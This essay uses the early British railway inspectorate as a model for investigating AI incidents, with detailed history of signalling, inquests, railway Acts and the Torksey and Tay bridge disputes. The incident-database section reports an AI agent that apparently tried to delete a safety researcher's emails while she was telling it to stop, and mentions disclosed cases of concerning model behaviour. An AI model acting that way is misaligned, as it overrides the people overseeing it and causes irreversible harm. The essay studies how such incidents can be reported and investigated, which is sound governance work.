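# Early Railway Accident Inspection as a Model for Investigating AI Incidents

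## Railways, inspectors and AI incidents

In 1840 the British Parliament allowed the Board of Trade, the government department that supervised railways until 1919, to send inspectors to examine them. The Board chose officers of the Royal Engineers, the army's engineering corps, and seldom had more than three or four at a time. These officers inspected new lines before they opened and investigated serious accidents. They could examine a railway, ask questions and publish their findings, but for almost fifty years they could not order a company to change a line that was already carrying passengers.

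Governments and researchers are now working out who should investigate when an AI system does serious harm or escapes the control of the company that built it. Current laws and bills differ over how much power such an investigator would have. The railway record is relevant to one part of this problem, which is how much investigators can achieve when they can inspect, ask questions and publish their findings but cannot order changes. The railway inspecting officers worked under that limit for two generations, repeatedly urging companies to adopt the same few safeguards, which the companies were free to refuse.

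### Private lines, and trains that could not stop

Private companies built Britain's railways. A new line usually meant a new company with its own investors, and each company needed its own Act of Parliament because only Parliament could give it the power to force owners to sell their land. Mergers later produced a few very large firms, while many small ones survived on very little money.

Parliament gave companies the power to build railways but showed little interest in safety law. On the opening day of the Liverpool and Manchester Railway in 1830, a locomotive hit William Huskisson, a Liverpool MP, who died a few hours later. Even then, the general view remained that a state which managed safety would become responsible for it, so the companies wrote most of the rules. According to *Is Lawrence Lessig's concept of "code v law" anticipated by the development*, an essay that compares railway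 signalling with internet regulation, the company rulebook mattered far more to a signalman's daily work than any statute.

Early trains could run for miles at 20 miles an hour or more, a pace no horse could sustain. Smooth metal wheels on smooth metal rails create little friction, so a modest engine can pull a heavy load, but the brakes have very little grip. In the middle of the nineteenth century, a train doing 30 miles an hour might need more than a kilometre to stop. Drivers could rarely see that far ahead, and at night or in fog they could see almost nothing, so they often spotted an obstruction too late to stop. Signalling exists to warn drivers in advance.

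### Block, interlocking and brake

Busy lines had two tracks, one for each direction, so an obvious danger was a train running into the back of the one ahead. The earliest protection was time-interval working. Station staff held the second train for five minutes after the first had left, let it leave with a caution during the next five, and let it go at full speed after ten. If the first train left at noon and broke down two miles out, the next driver would still get a clear signal at 12.10, because nobody at the station would know that the line was blocked. After a collision at Straffan in Ireland in 1853, one book advised passengers to climb out whenever their train stopped between stations and wait beside the track until it was ready to move.

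The block system separates trains by distance rather than time. The company divides the line into sections and admits a train to a section only when the previous train has left. The signalman at station A telegraphs station B to ask whether the line is clear, and B agrees only after seeing the red lamp on the previous train's last carriage, which shows that the train has not left carriages behind in the section. In the noon example, B never sees that lamp, so the second train stays at A. Inventors patented the electric telegraph in 1837, and a railway first used it for signalling in 1844, but most companies resisted the block system for years, arguing that they could not run enough trains under it.

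Trains also collide where tracks join. At a simple junction, a branch line meets a main line at one set of points, the movable rails that set the route. Signal 1 is for trains on the branch and signal 2 is for trains on the main line. The signalman has one lever for each signal and one for the points. If he has only a rulebook to work from, he must remember to clear signal 1 only when the points are set for the branch, and signal 2 only when they are set for the main line. If he forgets and clears both, two trains can converge on the same rails.

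Interlocking makes that mistake mechanically impossible. In the design that eventually won out, each lever slides a notched metal bar, and a loose piece of metal sits between the bars of levers 2 and 3. Pulling lever 2 pushes the loose piece into a notch in lever 3's bar and locks it, so the points cannot move while the main-line signal is clear. Pulling lever 3 first locks lever 2 instead. Another loose piece locks lever 1 until the signalman has pulled lever 3, so the two signals can never both show clear. The first interlocking device appeared in 1856. Lawrence Lessig, the legal scholar in the essay's title, argued that a system's design can govern conduct as law does, and the essay treats interlocking as a Victorian example. The companies' concern was cost, since a rule costs almost nothing to print, whereas somebody has to pay for a locking frame at every junction.

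The third safeguard is the continuous brake, which lets the driver brake every carriage. Without one, he depends on the engine and on guards turning hand brakes farther back. An automatic brake is a continuous brake held off by compressed air or a vacuum, so it applies itself if the train divides and the pressure or vacuum is lost. At Armagh in 1889, a crew uncoupled the rear half of a train that had stalled on a hill and left it standing on a hand brake, and it ran backwards into the train behind. An automatic brake should have applied itself as soon as the two halves parted. Within months, Parliament gave the Board of Trade power to compel companies to adopt the block system, interlocking and automatic brakes.

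### Four jobs

Public argument about "an AI regulator" or "an AI inspector" tends to treat four jobs as one. An approver decides beforehand whether a system, such as a railway line, is fit for use. An investigator works out how and why an accident happened. A regulator sets requirements and can make companies meet them, and a prosecutor asks a court to punish offenders. These jobs conflict, especially over testimony, because a signalman who expects his answers to convict him has good reason to keep quiet.

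Australia keeps rail accident investigation well apart from regulation and prosecution. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) conducts no-blame investigations, which look for causes in order to prevent a recurrence. It does not investigate to support regulatory or criminal action because, it says, this keeps people sharing safety information. A separate body, the national rail safety regulator (ONRSR), helps operators comply with the law. ONRSR describes the investigators as independent of both operators and regulators, and their inquiries may examine how well the regulation itself worked.

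Britain's inspecting officers investigated railway accidents and shared responsibility for approving new lines. From 1842 the Board of Trade could postpone a new line's opening if an inspector found that unfinished works or inadequate provision for running it would endanger the public. New lines therefore tended to open with the best practice of their day, while older ones stayed as they were. The inspectors looked into serious accidents from the start, although Parliament gave them formal powers to do so only in 1871. The same few men might pass a line as safe and later have to explain a crash on it, a conflict of interest that the Australian arrangement avoids.

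Before 1889 the inspectors had no regulatory power over lines already open, and they never prosecuted anyone. Coroners' juries and the criminal courts dealt with guilt, and the defendant was often a signalman. An inspector's report was typically five to twenty pages long. It set out the evidence, gave the cause and ended with recommendations, which the railway company had no legal duty to follow. The inquiries were meant to find causes rather than culprits, though the inspectors often named the people they thought were at fault.

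### What counts as an AI incident

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, or escapes its developer's control in a way that could have caused harm. Organisations that track incidents disagree about whether to include events that could have caused harm but didn't. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) includes them, but only where something outside the system prevented the harm. If a robot moves dangerously until a worker nearby cuts the power, the event counts. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, the event usually does not count, because the robot's own safeguard prevented the harm. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* gives a narrower definition, dating from May 2024, that requires actual harm. This definition is easier to apply, but it leaves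 out too much for an investigator, since an escape that hurt nobody can reveal the same fault as one that did.

Incident reporting means that a developer tells an authority something has happened, by choice or because the law requires it, while incident investigation means that someone other than the developer finds out how and why. The railway law of 1840 provided for both. Companies had to notify the Board of Trade of every accident that caused personal injury, and the Board could then send an officer to investigate. In AI, reporting has been more common than investigation. In September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed six more cases of worrying behaviour by its models, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. Even a candid disclosure like this can leave the developer as the only source of information about what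 happened. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) treats learning from reports as a separate design problem, alongside the choice between mandatory and voluntary channels and the handling of near misses.

Outside the companies, the Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that opened in November 2020. Its editors collect news articles, court filings and other public documents, and group those about the same event under one numbered incident. The entries include a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian and a facial recognition system that led to the arrest of an innocent person. In one from February 2026, an AI agent reportedly tried to delete a Meta safety researcher's emails while she was telling it to stop.

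The AI Incident Database held a little over 300 incidents when *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) described it two years after its launch. By the second half of September 2026, its incident numbers had reached 1697. The true total is somewhat lower because the editors retire duplicate numbers.

That growth is poor evidence of how often AI does harm. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counted 148 new entries between May and July 2026 and warned readers not to treat clusters among them as rates. For instance, a cluster of entries from Kosovo appeared because he had decided to work backwards through the local press there. The database's contributor list credits him with 902 new incidents, so much of the record depends on what one editor had time to read. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* sorts 1,600 of the incidents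 by cause and severity, and adds that the sample is biased because reporting is voluntary.

The database also includes allegations, and its editors do not try to settle all of them. They have no right to enter a company's offices, read its logs or question its engineers. An inspecting officer in 1840 was better placed in one respect, since the law let him enter any railway in the country and examine its stations, works, engines and carriages.

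### Who has made the comparison before

Writers who compare railways with AI have mostly focused on money and social upheaval. Wooldridge (2025), in *AI's Future May Be Written in Railroads' Past*, looks for warnings and lessons in the parallel between the two booms. *AI is the new iron road* (2026), a post by an author of railway histories, mentions safety only briefly. According to the post, regulation and monitoring of the railways came "quite soon" and led to the standards that companies had widely adopted by the end of the century. That description understates the delay, since Britain did not make the block system enforceable until 1889.

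Lawyers have used the American case. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) describes an 1871 collision at Revere, near Boston, that killed 29 people. An investigation found that the railroad had broken no existing law, and the paper cites this as a sign of how far the technology had advanced beyond the legal tools for governing it.

*What the first 100 years of the railways can teach us* (Parsons, Rivett and Anderson, 2023) comes closest to a comparison of accidents. It draws lessons for self-driving road vehicles from early British railway disasters and the better designs that followed. Chadwick's *What rail accidents can tell us about software engineering* does something similar for programmers, and begins with the advice to take post-mortems seriously.

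People who design incident systems for AI usually look to other industries. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, points to nuclear power and aviation as the models for AI incident reporting and investigation. Carl Macrae, a researcher at the University of Nottingham, argues in a draft paper that accident investigators have spent more than a century working out principles that AI governance could borrow. Little has been written directly about the Board of Trade's inspectors as a precedent for AI. Aviation is the more natural model in many ways, but air accident investigators today send recommendations to a regulator that can ground the aircraft, and the railway inspecting officers of 1840 had no such regulator.

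## How the first railway inspectors investigated, 1840 to 1871

On Friday 7 August 1840, a train carrying passengers and goods came off the rails at Howden in Yorkshire, on the Hull and Selby Railway. One wagon held a large iron casting, part of a weighing machine for Hull station. The casting was too big for the wagon and hung over the edge, held only by ropes. Trendall (2026), in *An Early Railway Accident and An Early Railway Policeman*, quotes the inquest evidence of Jonathan Dunn, a constable in the railway's own police, who was beside the line as the train passed. Dunn saw something hanging over the side and mentioned it to a man mending the track, and then they heard a great crash. The casting had fallen onto the rails and derailed the carriages behind it. Three passengers died on the spot and two people died later. Dunn saw a half-inch rope, which the metal had apparently sawn to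 pieces, but no chain.

Sir Frederic Smith, the first inspecting officer, took evidence from Dunn and others and wrote the first report by an inspector for the Board of Trade. He recommended that the foreman of the goods department inspect goods wagons himself and confirm in writing that he had done so.

The derailment Smith was investigating happened three days before the Board had the legal power to appoint inspectors. The UK Parliament's *Railway Regulation Act 1840*, which gave it that power, received royal assent on 10 August.

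### What the law allowed before 1871

The 1840 Act dealt mainly with information. Companies had to give a month's notice before opening a line and, when the Board asked, submit returns of their traffic, charges and accidents. A company that wilfully held back a return for more than thirty days forfeited £20 for each further day, and a company officer who wilfully falsified one committed a crime. Anyone who obstructed an inspector risked a £10 fine, with up to three months in prison if they didn't pay.

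The inspector himself had the right to enter and examine the railway. The sections that created his post did not mention finding the cause of an accident, and they did not oblige a signalman to answer him or a company to show him its books. Their wording does not support Warburton's claim in *The Railway Inspectorate* that the inspectors already held the power of inquiry in 1840.

The UK Parliament's *Railway Regulation Act 1842* let the Board postpone the opening of an unsafe line. It also widened the duty to report by letting the Board demand returns of serious accidents whether or not anyone had been hurt. A company that took longer than fourteen days to send a return owed £5 a day. The returns were privileged, so no court could receive them as evidence. A company could therefore tell the Board about a narrow escape without giving evidence to a passenger who was suing it.

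Neither Act expressly authorised accident inquiries, so for thirty years the inquiries depended on the companies' cooperation. The companies had some reason to cooperate, because an inspector could enter their sites without their consent and, from 1842, his department could delay the opening of their next line.

### The course of an inquiry

When the Board heard of an accident, it wrote to one of its inspectors and told him to find out what had happened. The table gives the dates for four cases. The Board of Trade's 1856 report on Bangor concerned a mail train and a special goods train running on the same line. At Atherstone, according to the Board's report, a collision between a cattle train and the Scottish mail killed ten people. Captain Rich reported on the Staplehurst accident, which killed ten and injured forty. The Board's *BoT Report into Accident at Brierfield*, written after Parliament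 had given inquiries a legal basis, took only three pages to cover a collision at a station near Burnley.

| Accident | Instruction to the inspector | Report | Days from accident to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangor, 10 March 1856 | 14 March | 24 March | 14 |
| Atherstone, 16 November 1860 | 19 November | 14 January 1861 | 59 |
| Staplehurst, 9 June 1865 | 10 June | 21 June | 12 |
| Brierfield, 30 October 1876 | 1 November | 8 November | 9 |

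The inspector then went to the scene. After an accident at Burnley on 12 July 1852, he arrived on 20 July and questioned the company's staff, according to the Board of Trade's papers on the case. If he suspected the track or a machine, he also had to examine it as an engineer. In March 1853, after a fatal accident at Dixon Fold on the line between Bolton and Manchester, the inspector sat in on the inquest. According to his report to the Board of Trade, the coroner asked him to tell the jury what condition the track was in, so he inspected it. In 1861 Captain Tyler had to explain why a locomotive boiler had burst near Rugby.

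The inspector addressed his report to the Board rather than to the company or a court, and the Board's secretary sent the company a copy. Tyler signed his Rugby report on 30 July 1861, and on 2 August the Board forwarded it to the London and North Western Railway with a request that the company lay it before its directors. That request mattered because the directors decided what the company spent, whereas the engineer or superintendent who had met the inspector might not. When the Board sent Rich's report on Staplehurst, it wrote that it hoped the directors would give his recommendations their "careful consideration", and it had no power to insist on more.

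Publishing the report was the last step in an investigation. On 30 April 1866 a collision at Caterham Junction, south of London, killed three people. Hansard, the official record of parliamentary debates, shows that an MP asked about the result of the inquiry within a month. The minister replied that the inspector, Colonel William Yolland, had traced the collision to the practice of starting trains by hand signals. The company had been sent a copy of the report, and Parliament would receive one in a few days. By then the company had already decided to give up the practice.

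### Brockley Whins, 1870

In December 1870 a fatal collision happened on the North Eastern Railway at Brockley Whins, near Newcastle. A coroner's jury and Colonel Yolland investigated it separately and blamed different people.

*Is Lawrence Lessig's concept of "code v law" anticipated by the development* points out that the jury criticised a railwayman for an action that was part of his duty. He could have avoided this only by disobeying his instructions. Yolland wrote that the company's management was "wholly to blame", and that he had first drawn attention to the danger, the lack of interlocking, nearly fifteen years earlier. He said that inquests were "singularly ill calculated to ascertain the real causes of railway accidents", and he suspected that companies sometimes found them useful for hiding mismanagement from the public.

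A jury that wants to know whose action caused a collision will usually name the last man to touch the equipment. Yolland instead asked why the company had let its safety depend on that man, and the people responsible for that were those who had chosen the layout and declined to pay for a better one.

Yolland recommended that the company alter the points. On 18 May 1871 *The Times* published a statement that the company had not done so and that a second, similar accident had followed. Sir Henry Selwin-Ibbetson raised the matter in the Commons a week later. According to Hansard, the President of the Board of Trade, Chichester Fortescue, cited a letter in which the railway's chairman said the company had finished the alterations on 27 April. The chairman wrote that until then staff had sometimes had to send an arriving train briefly onto the other line of rails, protected by signals 1,000 yards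 away. He said passengers might have thought this dangerous, but no accident to a train had occurred.

The company carried out an inspector's recommendation within five months of the collision, without a legal order and before the newspaper complained. That is a fair result for an inspector who had no power to compel it. But the work fixed only one place, and only after people had died there, although Yolland had been giving his general warning since the mid-1850s. The minister also relied on a letter from the company as evidence that the work was complete.

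### Why inquests were poor at finding causes

An inquest was a public hearing into a death, held by a coroner with a local jury. Most took place in pubs within a few days of the death, and until the 1920s the jurors had to view the body. The coroner's authority depended on where the body lay. At Howden, Trendall writes, people had carried the dead to a pub before anyone realised that it was in the next coroner's district. They had to carry the bodies back to the stream that marked the boundary so that the jury could see them, and the coroner then held the inquest in a farmhouse. The two people who died later had a separate inquest, so one fallen casting led to two inquests and Smith's inquiry.

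Jurors were seldom equipped to judge technical questions. In October 1872 the jury at an inquest into an accident at Kelvedon in Essex had to decide whether the sleepers under the rails were rotten, as many witnesses said, or perfect, as the company's officials said. The Spectator, a weekly magazine, thought it absurd to ask a local lawyer and twelve small tradesmen and labourers whether a great company's chairman and its experts were telling the truth. Evidence about signals was just as hard to judge. After a collision on the York and North Midland Railway in 1840, some witnesses swore that the staff had given the proper signals and that the approaching engine was visible 600 yards off. The engineer said he had seen only white lights until he was within 150 yards, according to The Spectator's report of the inquest.

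Companies also gave the jury their own explanation early. *Frightful Accident on the North Kent Railway* (2024) reproduces a newspaper account of a collision at Lewisham in 1857. As soon as workers had cleared the dead and injured from the line, the railway's superintendent and a Mr Foord began an inquiry. Foord soon concluded that the pointsman was to blame for not changing a signal. The company's engineer then told the inquest that the signalman and the driver had been negligent. The Open University's *Death on the tracks* (2016) reprints a report of an 1853 inquest at Guy's Hospital in London, where witnesses disputed what a signal had shown. The company's managers and solicitors were in the room, while a signalman was unlikely to have a solicitor of his own.

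Juries did sometimes blame companies. The Howden jury found "great and inexcusable negligence" in the packing of the casting and imposed a deodand of fifty guineas. A deodand was a medieval forfeit on the object that had caused a death, which angry juries had turned into a fine on railways. The railway companies strongly encouraged Parliament to abolish deodands, and when it did so in 1846, juries lost the only financial penalty they could impose.

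Some later juries did better than Yolland's remarks suggest. In 1851 a jury whose findings appear in Dickens Journals Online considered not only the pointsman but also the running of trains on a single track, which it said demanded "almost superhuman" care from the staff. The National Archives' *Record revealed* quotes the verdict on a rope-hauled train that ran away at Goathland in Yorkshire in 1864, killing two people. The jury found that the rope was too worn for its work and that the company's senior officers had no proper system for examining it. In 1851 the Spectator's *Laws of Railway Accidents* praised a Selby coroner for very ably exposing the causes of an accident.

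Yolland was therefore too sweeping. A good coroner could uncover a worn rope or a dangerous way of working. But an inquest required a death, so juries never considered narrow escapes, and each jury heard about only one accident. An inspector investigated many accidents and could recognise a fault he had seen elsewhere. Yolland could link Brockley Whins to a warning he had given almost fifteen years earlier, which no jury could have done.

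### The Act of 1871

Parliament gave accident inquiries a clear legal basis on 14 August 1871. Section 3 of the UK Parliament's *Regulation of Railways Act, 1871* let the Board appoint inspectors to inquire into the cause of accidents as well as to inspect railways. The same section forbade them to exercise "any powers of interference in the affairs of any company", so they could not correct the problems they found. The dispute over whether anyone should compel the companies to act went on for another eighteen years.

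Section 4 allowed an inspector to enter and inspect any railway during an inquiry, now expressly including its offices and machinery. He could summon anyone who managed or worked for a railway company and require answers, and he could make the company produce any books, papers and documents he considered important. The power to demand documents would have been especially useful against management, since a rulebook or an unanswered letter might show that the directors had known about a danger, which the wreckage could not.

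Section 5 extended the Board's control over openings to cover new junctions, stations, level crossings and extra tracks on lines that an inspector had already passed. A company that rebuilt part of an old railway now had to satisfy an inspector about the new part, although he still had no authority over the rest.

Section 6 required companies to notify the Board of any accident that killed or injured someone. They also had to report any collision involving a passenger train and any passenger train that left the rails, even if nobody was hurt. The Board could add other kinds of accident likely to cause death or injury. Companies had to send notice by the earliest practicable post, or by telegraph for any class of accident the Board chose, and each failure to do so could cost them £20.

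Section 7 provided for two levels of inquiry. Usually an inspector investigated alone, with the power to require answers but not to administer an oath. For a serious case the Board could order a formal investigation in open court, before a judge, a magistrate or an inspector with expert or legal help, and this court could take evidence on oath. Both kinds of inquiry ended in a report to the Board on the causes and circumstances of the accident, with any observations the investigators thought right. The Board had to publish every report but could choose how.

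Section 8 allowed the Board, if a coroner asked in writing, to send an inspector or another expert to sit with him as an assessor. The assessor's own report would then be published. This made official the kind of help that the inspector had given informally at Dixon Fold. By 1895, according to a minister's statement to the Commons recorded in Hansard, the Board normally sent an inspecting officer whenever a coroner asked for technical assistance.

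Section 11 set a fine of up to £10 for a witness who stayed away or refused to answer, and up to £10 a day for anyone who withheld a document. If someone physically obstructed an inspector, the inspector could seize and hold them until a magistrate was available. The fines were small for a large railway, but refusing to cooperate was now an offence.

The privilege of 1842 covered companies' returns, but nothing in the 1871 Act gave similar protection to what a signalman told an inspector, which left a question important to railwaymen unsettled. By later practice courts could not use such evidence, but the essay on signalling and internet law found no statute behind the rule.

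Formal investigations were rare. Warburton counts the inquiry into the fall of the Tay Bridge in 1879 among the few. But the power to hold them lasted for more than a century. After three trains collided near Clapham Junction in London in December 1988, the government appointed a barrister to hold a formal investigation under the Act of 1871, and he reported his findings in *Investigation into the Clapham Junction Railway Accident* (Hidden, 1989).

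### Who read the reports

At first the reports were largely papers for Parliament. Laffan's *Railway Accident (Sutton Tunnel)*, on a fatal collision in April 1851, is headed "Copy" and was apparently a return that Parliament had called for. By 1852 the Board was printing its reports in series, each with the covering letter to the company, and the Burnley case was number 25 in an appendix. The reports for 1856 also sorted accidents by cause. They listed the Bangor collision under accidents "appertaining to the management", among collisions between trains following each other on the same line. This grouping made it much easier for a reader to see that several accidents had a common cause.

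Journalists used the inspectors' findings. In 1853 Captain Wynn, an inspector, criticised a stretch of track as too weak for a train even at moderate speed. The Spectator took his opinion as official proof that going faster than twenty miles an hour on such lines endangered passengers' lives. It then accused railway managers of knowingly running that risk for profit. Without Wynn's opinion, the managers would have found the accusation easier to dismiss. By 1871, as Brockley Whins showed, people outside the industry knew what an inspector had recommended and were checking whether the company had done it.

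The Board also used the reports to reach companies that had not yet had a similar accident. In 1882 it sent the railway companies a circular about a report by Yolland on an accident to an empty coal train that January, which survives in The National Archives. It had a stronger method for new lines. From April 1858 it sent companies a printed list of the main safety measures its inspectors wanted to see before a line opened, and it revised the list as practice changed. If the engineers planning a railway ignored the list, the Board could postpone the opening.

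One early suggestion spread widely without any such pressure. In October 1840 Captain Melhuish, on his first inspection, found that trains were often unpunctual because the clocks in different towns disagreed by as much as ten or fifteen minutes. He proposed that every railway keep London time, and Warburton credits him with the "railway time" that the companies adopted. A common clock made the companies' timetables easier to run and cost them very little, unlike most of what the inspectors asked for later.

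### A few men with long careers

The Board did all this with three or four inspecting officers at a time, but they tended to stay in the job. Forty-one served between 1840 and 1990, for an average of fourteen years each, and all but the last three were soldiers.

The best workload figures are for Charles Hutchinson, who was an inspector from 1867 to 1895. Steamindex's *Inspecting Officers (Railways)*, a collection of short biographies, credits him with 1,100 accident inquiries, 6,500 inspections of railways and tramways, and 1,250,000 miles of travel. That averages one inquiry every nine or ten days, plus more than four inspections a week. At that pace he can't have spent long on most inquiries, but he saw more accidents, on more companies' lines, than almost anyone employed by a single railway.

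Railway companies also valued the inspectors' experience. The 1840 Act barred anyone from becoming an inspector within a year of being a director or paid officer of a railway, but it did not stop inspectors from leaving to join one. Captain Joshua Coddington, an inspector from 1844 to 1847, received frequent offers from companies while in the post. He resigned to become general manager of the Caledonian Railway, on what Steamindex calls "very advantageous terms", with ten years' security.

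## Bridges that tested the inspectors' authority

An inspector's strongest power over a company was to delay the opening of a new line, but this power could also expose him to criticism. If he refused a line, he had to defend his judgment against its engineer, and if he passed one that later failed, people would question his inspection.

### The North British line, 1846

Major-General Charles Pasley became inspector-general of railways in 1841, at 61. He had founded the army's practical training in engineering, written a treatise on sieges and done serious research on cement. He was still clearing the wreck of a warship off Portsmouth when he took the post. As an inspector, he criticised companies for opening lines hastily and to poor standards.

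In June 1846 Pasley approved the North British Railway's new line from Edinburgh to Berwick. Heavy rain in September damaged its bridges and earthworks so badly that trains could not use nineteen miles of it. The company put up temporary works to restore the service. Pasley approved these verbally, and some of them also proved faulty. Newspapers attacked him, and in November a reorganisation of the inspectorate abolished his post. One of his subordinates left at the same time, so the change may not have been aimed at Pasley alone, but it came within weeks of the failures.

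Pasley could judge the line's current condition from an inspection in June, but not what a wet autumn would do to its fresh embankments. He had no authority to come back and close the line if they began to slip.

### Torksey Viaduct, 1849

Captain Lintorn Simmons made the opposite decision three years later. On 21 December 1849 he inspected a viaduct over the River Trent at Torksey, built for the Manchester, Sheffield and Lincolnshire Railway. Its engineer, John Fowler, had crossed the river with two 130-foot spans of box girders, which are long hollow beams of riveted wrought-iron plate. Historic England's *Torksey Viaduct over River Trent* lists it as one of the earliest examples of the method.

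Simmons had good reason to be careful. He had investigated the collapse of a bridge over the River Dee at Chester in 1847, when a cast-iron girder broke under a train and five people died. Robert Stephenson, one of the most famous engineers in the country, had designed that bridge. According to the trade magazine Rail Engineer, Simmons tested the Torksey viaduct by having two locomotives and their tenders placed on each track above one span. The span sank by almost an inch and a quarter, more than he had expected, and he also thought the riveting imperfect. He refused to approve the viaduct until the company had strengthened it.

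Fowler replied that Simmons had taken the test engines to weigh 80 tons when they weighed 148. The correction helped Fowler's case, because a girder that sinks an inch and a quarter under 148 tons is much stiffer than one that sinks as far under 80. Simmons redid his calculations but kept his original conclusion, and a second trial with six locomotives did not change his mind.

Fowler then asked Simmons exactly what he wanted. Simmons answered that the pressure on the girders' top plates should not exceed five tons per square inch when one span carried 400 tons, including its own weight of 164 tons. Fowler protested that Eaton Hodgkinson, the mathematician who had helped develop the box girder, considered eight tons perfectly safe. Simmons pointed out that Hodgkinson's figure was for a girder without joints.

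An argument about how the two spans worked together settled the matter. When a load bends a beam that rests on a support at each end, it squeezes the top and stretches the bottom. The builders at Torksey had joined the girders over the central pier, so each side of the bridge had one continuous girder across three supports, but Simmons treated each span as a separate beam. When a train pushed one span down, the iron on the far side of the pier held it back. Above the pier the girder bent the other way, with its top stretched and its bottom squeezed. There had to be a point between the pier and the middle of the loaded span where the girder did not bend, and the part between that point and the river bank behaved like a shorter beam.

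Two other engineers, Charles Wild and William Pole, investigated this independently, one by experiment and one by calculation. They found that the shorter beam was about 108 feet long. Under an evenly spread load, the greatest bending in a beam rises with the square of its length, so going from 130 feet to 108 reduces it by nearly a third. Their result for the top plates was about 4.6 tons per square inch, within Simmons's limit. The same calculation for separate spans gives about 6.7 tons, well above the limit. The two sides could therefore agree on the load and the limit and still disagree on whether the viaduct was safe.

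On 26 March 1850 Fowler, Pole and Wild met Simmons and another inspector on the viaduct. They loaded one span with wagons weighing 144 tons and used a telescope to measure how far the girder sank at ten-foot intervals. The largest difference from their predictions was 0.13 inches.

By then the Institution of Civil Engineers, the profession's leading body, had discussed the case and declared Simmons wrong, and the inspectors faced the threat of a parliamentary inquiry if they held out. They approved the viaduct without changes to the girders, and it opened in April. Simmons still disputed much of what Fowler had written and insisted that the company lay no more than two inches of ballast on the bridge, to keep its weight down. According to *Torksey Viaduct*, an entry in the online industrial history Grace's Guide, the permission left the company to use the bridge at its own risk.

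By later standards Fowler was right. Engineers now routinely allow for continuity in a girder of this kind, and Grace's Guide credits the Torksey dispute with drawing attention to it. The viaduct carried passenger trains until 1959. The company strengthened the river spans in 1877 and 1897, but Historic England attributes the 1877 work to heavier traffic, which Simmons had not been asked to judge.

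Simmons's refusal still did some good. He complained that Fowler had mentioned continuity only casually before using it to answer him, and nobody had measured its effect on the finished bridge. The delay of about four months gave the company a reason to produce the calculation and test it in front of him. A less cautious officer might never have seen the calculation or the test. Grace's Guide records that Captain Wynne had approved a similar Fowler bridge with even longer spans near Gainsborough in 1848.

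### Soldiers as judges of civil engineering

Charles Manby, the Institution's secretary, said after Torksey that the officers had undoubted skill in their own military duties, but that control of civil works put them in "a false position". Critics returned to the point later in the 1850s. During the Crimean War the government had hired civilian contractors to build a railway from the harbour at Balaclava to the siege lines. The critics asked why army engineers were the best people to inspect civilian railways if they were not the best people to build a military one.

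It was a fair question, but Torksey is a weaker example than the Institution believed. Rail Engineer notes that only Hodgkinson and his partner William Fairbairn, whose firm made the girders, really understood them at the time. Simmons admitted he was no expert, and Fowler was hardly more qualified. Many of the members who condemned Simmons also disliked inspection in principle. One of them, Charles Vignoles, called the "legislative interference" he had faced earlier "extremely obnoxious".

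The engineers who did know railway bridges had railway companies as clients. An army officer could tell a company that its bridge was unsafe without losing business. The Board and its successors continued to recruit inspectors from the Royal Engineers until the late 1960s. This made the inspectors independent, but it did not help an officer assess a kind of structure that hardly anyone had built before.

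### The Tay Bridge

The North British Railway's bridge over the Firth of Tay at Dundee was about two miles long. In October 1869 its designer, Thomas Bouch, wrote to Colonel Yolland to ask whether he needed to allow for wind on open lattice girders in spans of up to 200 feet. He thought not, and said he wanted to follow the Board of Trade's views. Yolland replied three days later that the inspectors did not allow for wind on such spans. *Court of Inquiry Findings*, a modern account of the disaster that prints both letters, adds that Bouch later lengthened most of the high spans to 245 feet.

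He also replaced the brick piers he had planned with lighter ones made of cast-iron columns, because test borings had misled him about the depth of solid rock under the river. Diagonal iron ties braced the columns against each other. The Open University's *Building the bridge* describes how a gale during construction blew girders into the water and killed a worker. The girders were hanging on temporary pins, so the accident proved little about the finished bridge, but it was a warning about the wind at the site.

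Major-General Charles Hutchinson began his inspection on 25 February 1878 and spent three days on it, a long time for such a busy inspector. The Open University's *Further evidence on stability* reports that he ran six new goods engines, weighing 438 tons together, across the bridge at up to 40 miles an hour and watched for movement with a theodolite, a surveyor's instrument for measuring angles. The longest girders sank about an inch. He also climbed into one of the high piers and held on to the columns and braces while the engines passed overhead. He found the sideways movement very slight and the whole structure very stiff.

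The weather was good on all three days. Hutchinson wrote that he would like, if possible, to come back and watch a train cross in a high wind, but he never did. He passed the bridge for passenger trains and recommended a limit of 25 miles an hour.

On the evening of 28 December 1879, a violent storm blew almost straight across the Tay Bridge. The high girders fell into the river with a train inside them. Nobody on board survived, and there are 59 known victims.

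### What the inquiry found

The Board ordered a formal investigation under the Act of 1871 and appointed three commissioners. Henry Rothery, who presided, was a lawyer and the official in charge of inquiries into shipwrecks. William Barlow was president of the Institution of Civil Engineers. The third was Yolland, by then the chief inspecting officer.

All three agreed that the piers' cross-bracing and its fastenings had been too weak for the gale. Each tie was bolted to lugs, small projections that the foundry had cast as part of the column. The foundry had also cast the bolt holes, which came out slightly conical, so a bolt pressed on one edge of its hole instead of along the whole surface. In tests the lugs bore no more than a third of the load their thickness suggested. Some columns were much thicker on one side than on the other. Foundry workers had filled flaws in the castings with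 a paste of beeswax, resin, iron filings and lampblack, which looked like metal when rubbed.

Bouch said he had made no special allowance for wind. He cited Yolland's letter and advice from the Astronomer Royal that a wind pressure of ten pounds per square foot was reasonable for a proposed bridge over the Firth of Forth. The Astronomer Royal told the inquiry that his advice applied only to that bridge. Expert witnesses differed widely over the right figure, with one engineer saying he would have designed for 28 pounds and another for 50. When Rothery asked why the bracing was weaker than on one of Bouch's earlier viaducts, Bouch said the older kind cost much more.

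Poor workmanship may have mattered as much as the missing allowance for wind. Rothery accepted that the bridge might have withstood 60 pounds or more if the contractor had built it properly to the plans. Engineers still argue about the order in which the parts failed, and some think the train left the rails first or that repeated strain had cracked the lugs. *A Conflict of Interest at the Tay Bridge Disaster Inquiry* (Shiels, 2022) finds that most modern commentators agree with the court about the bracing.

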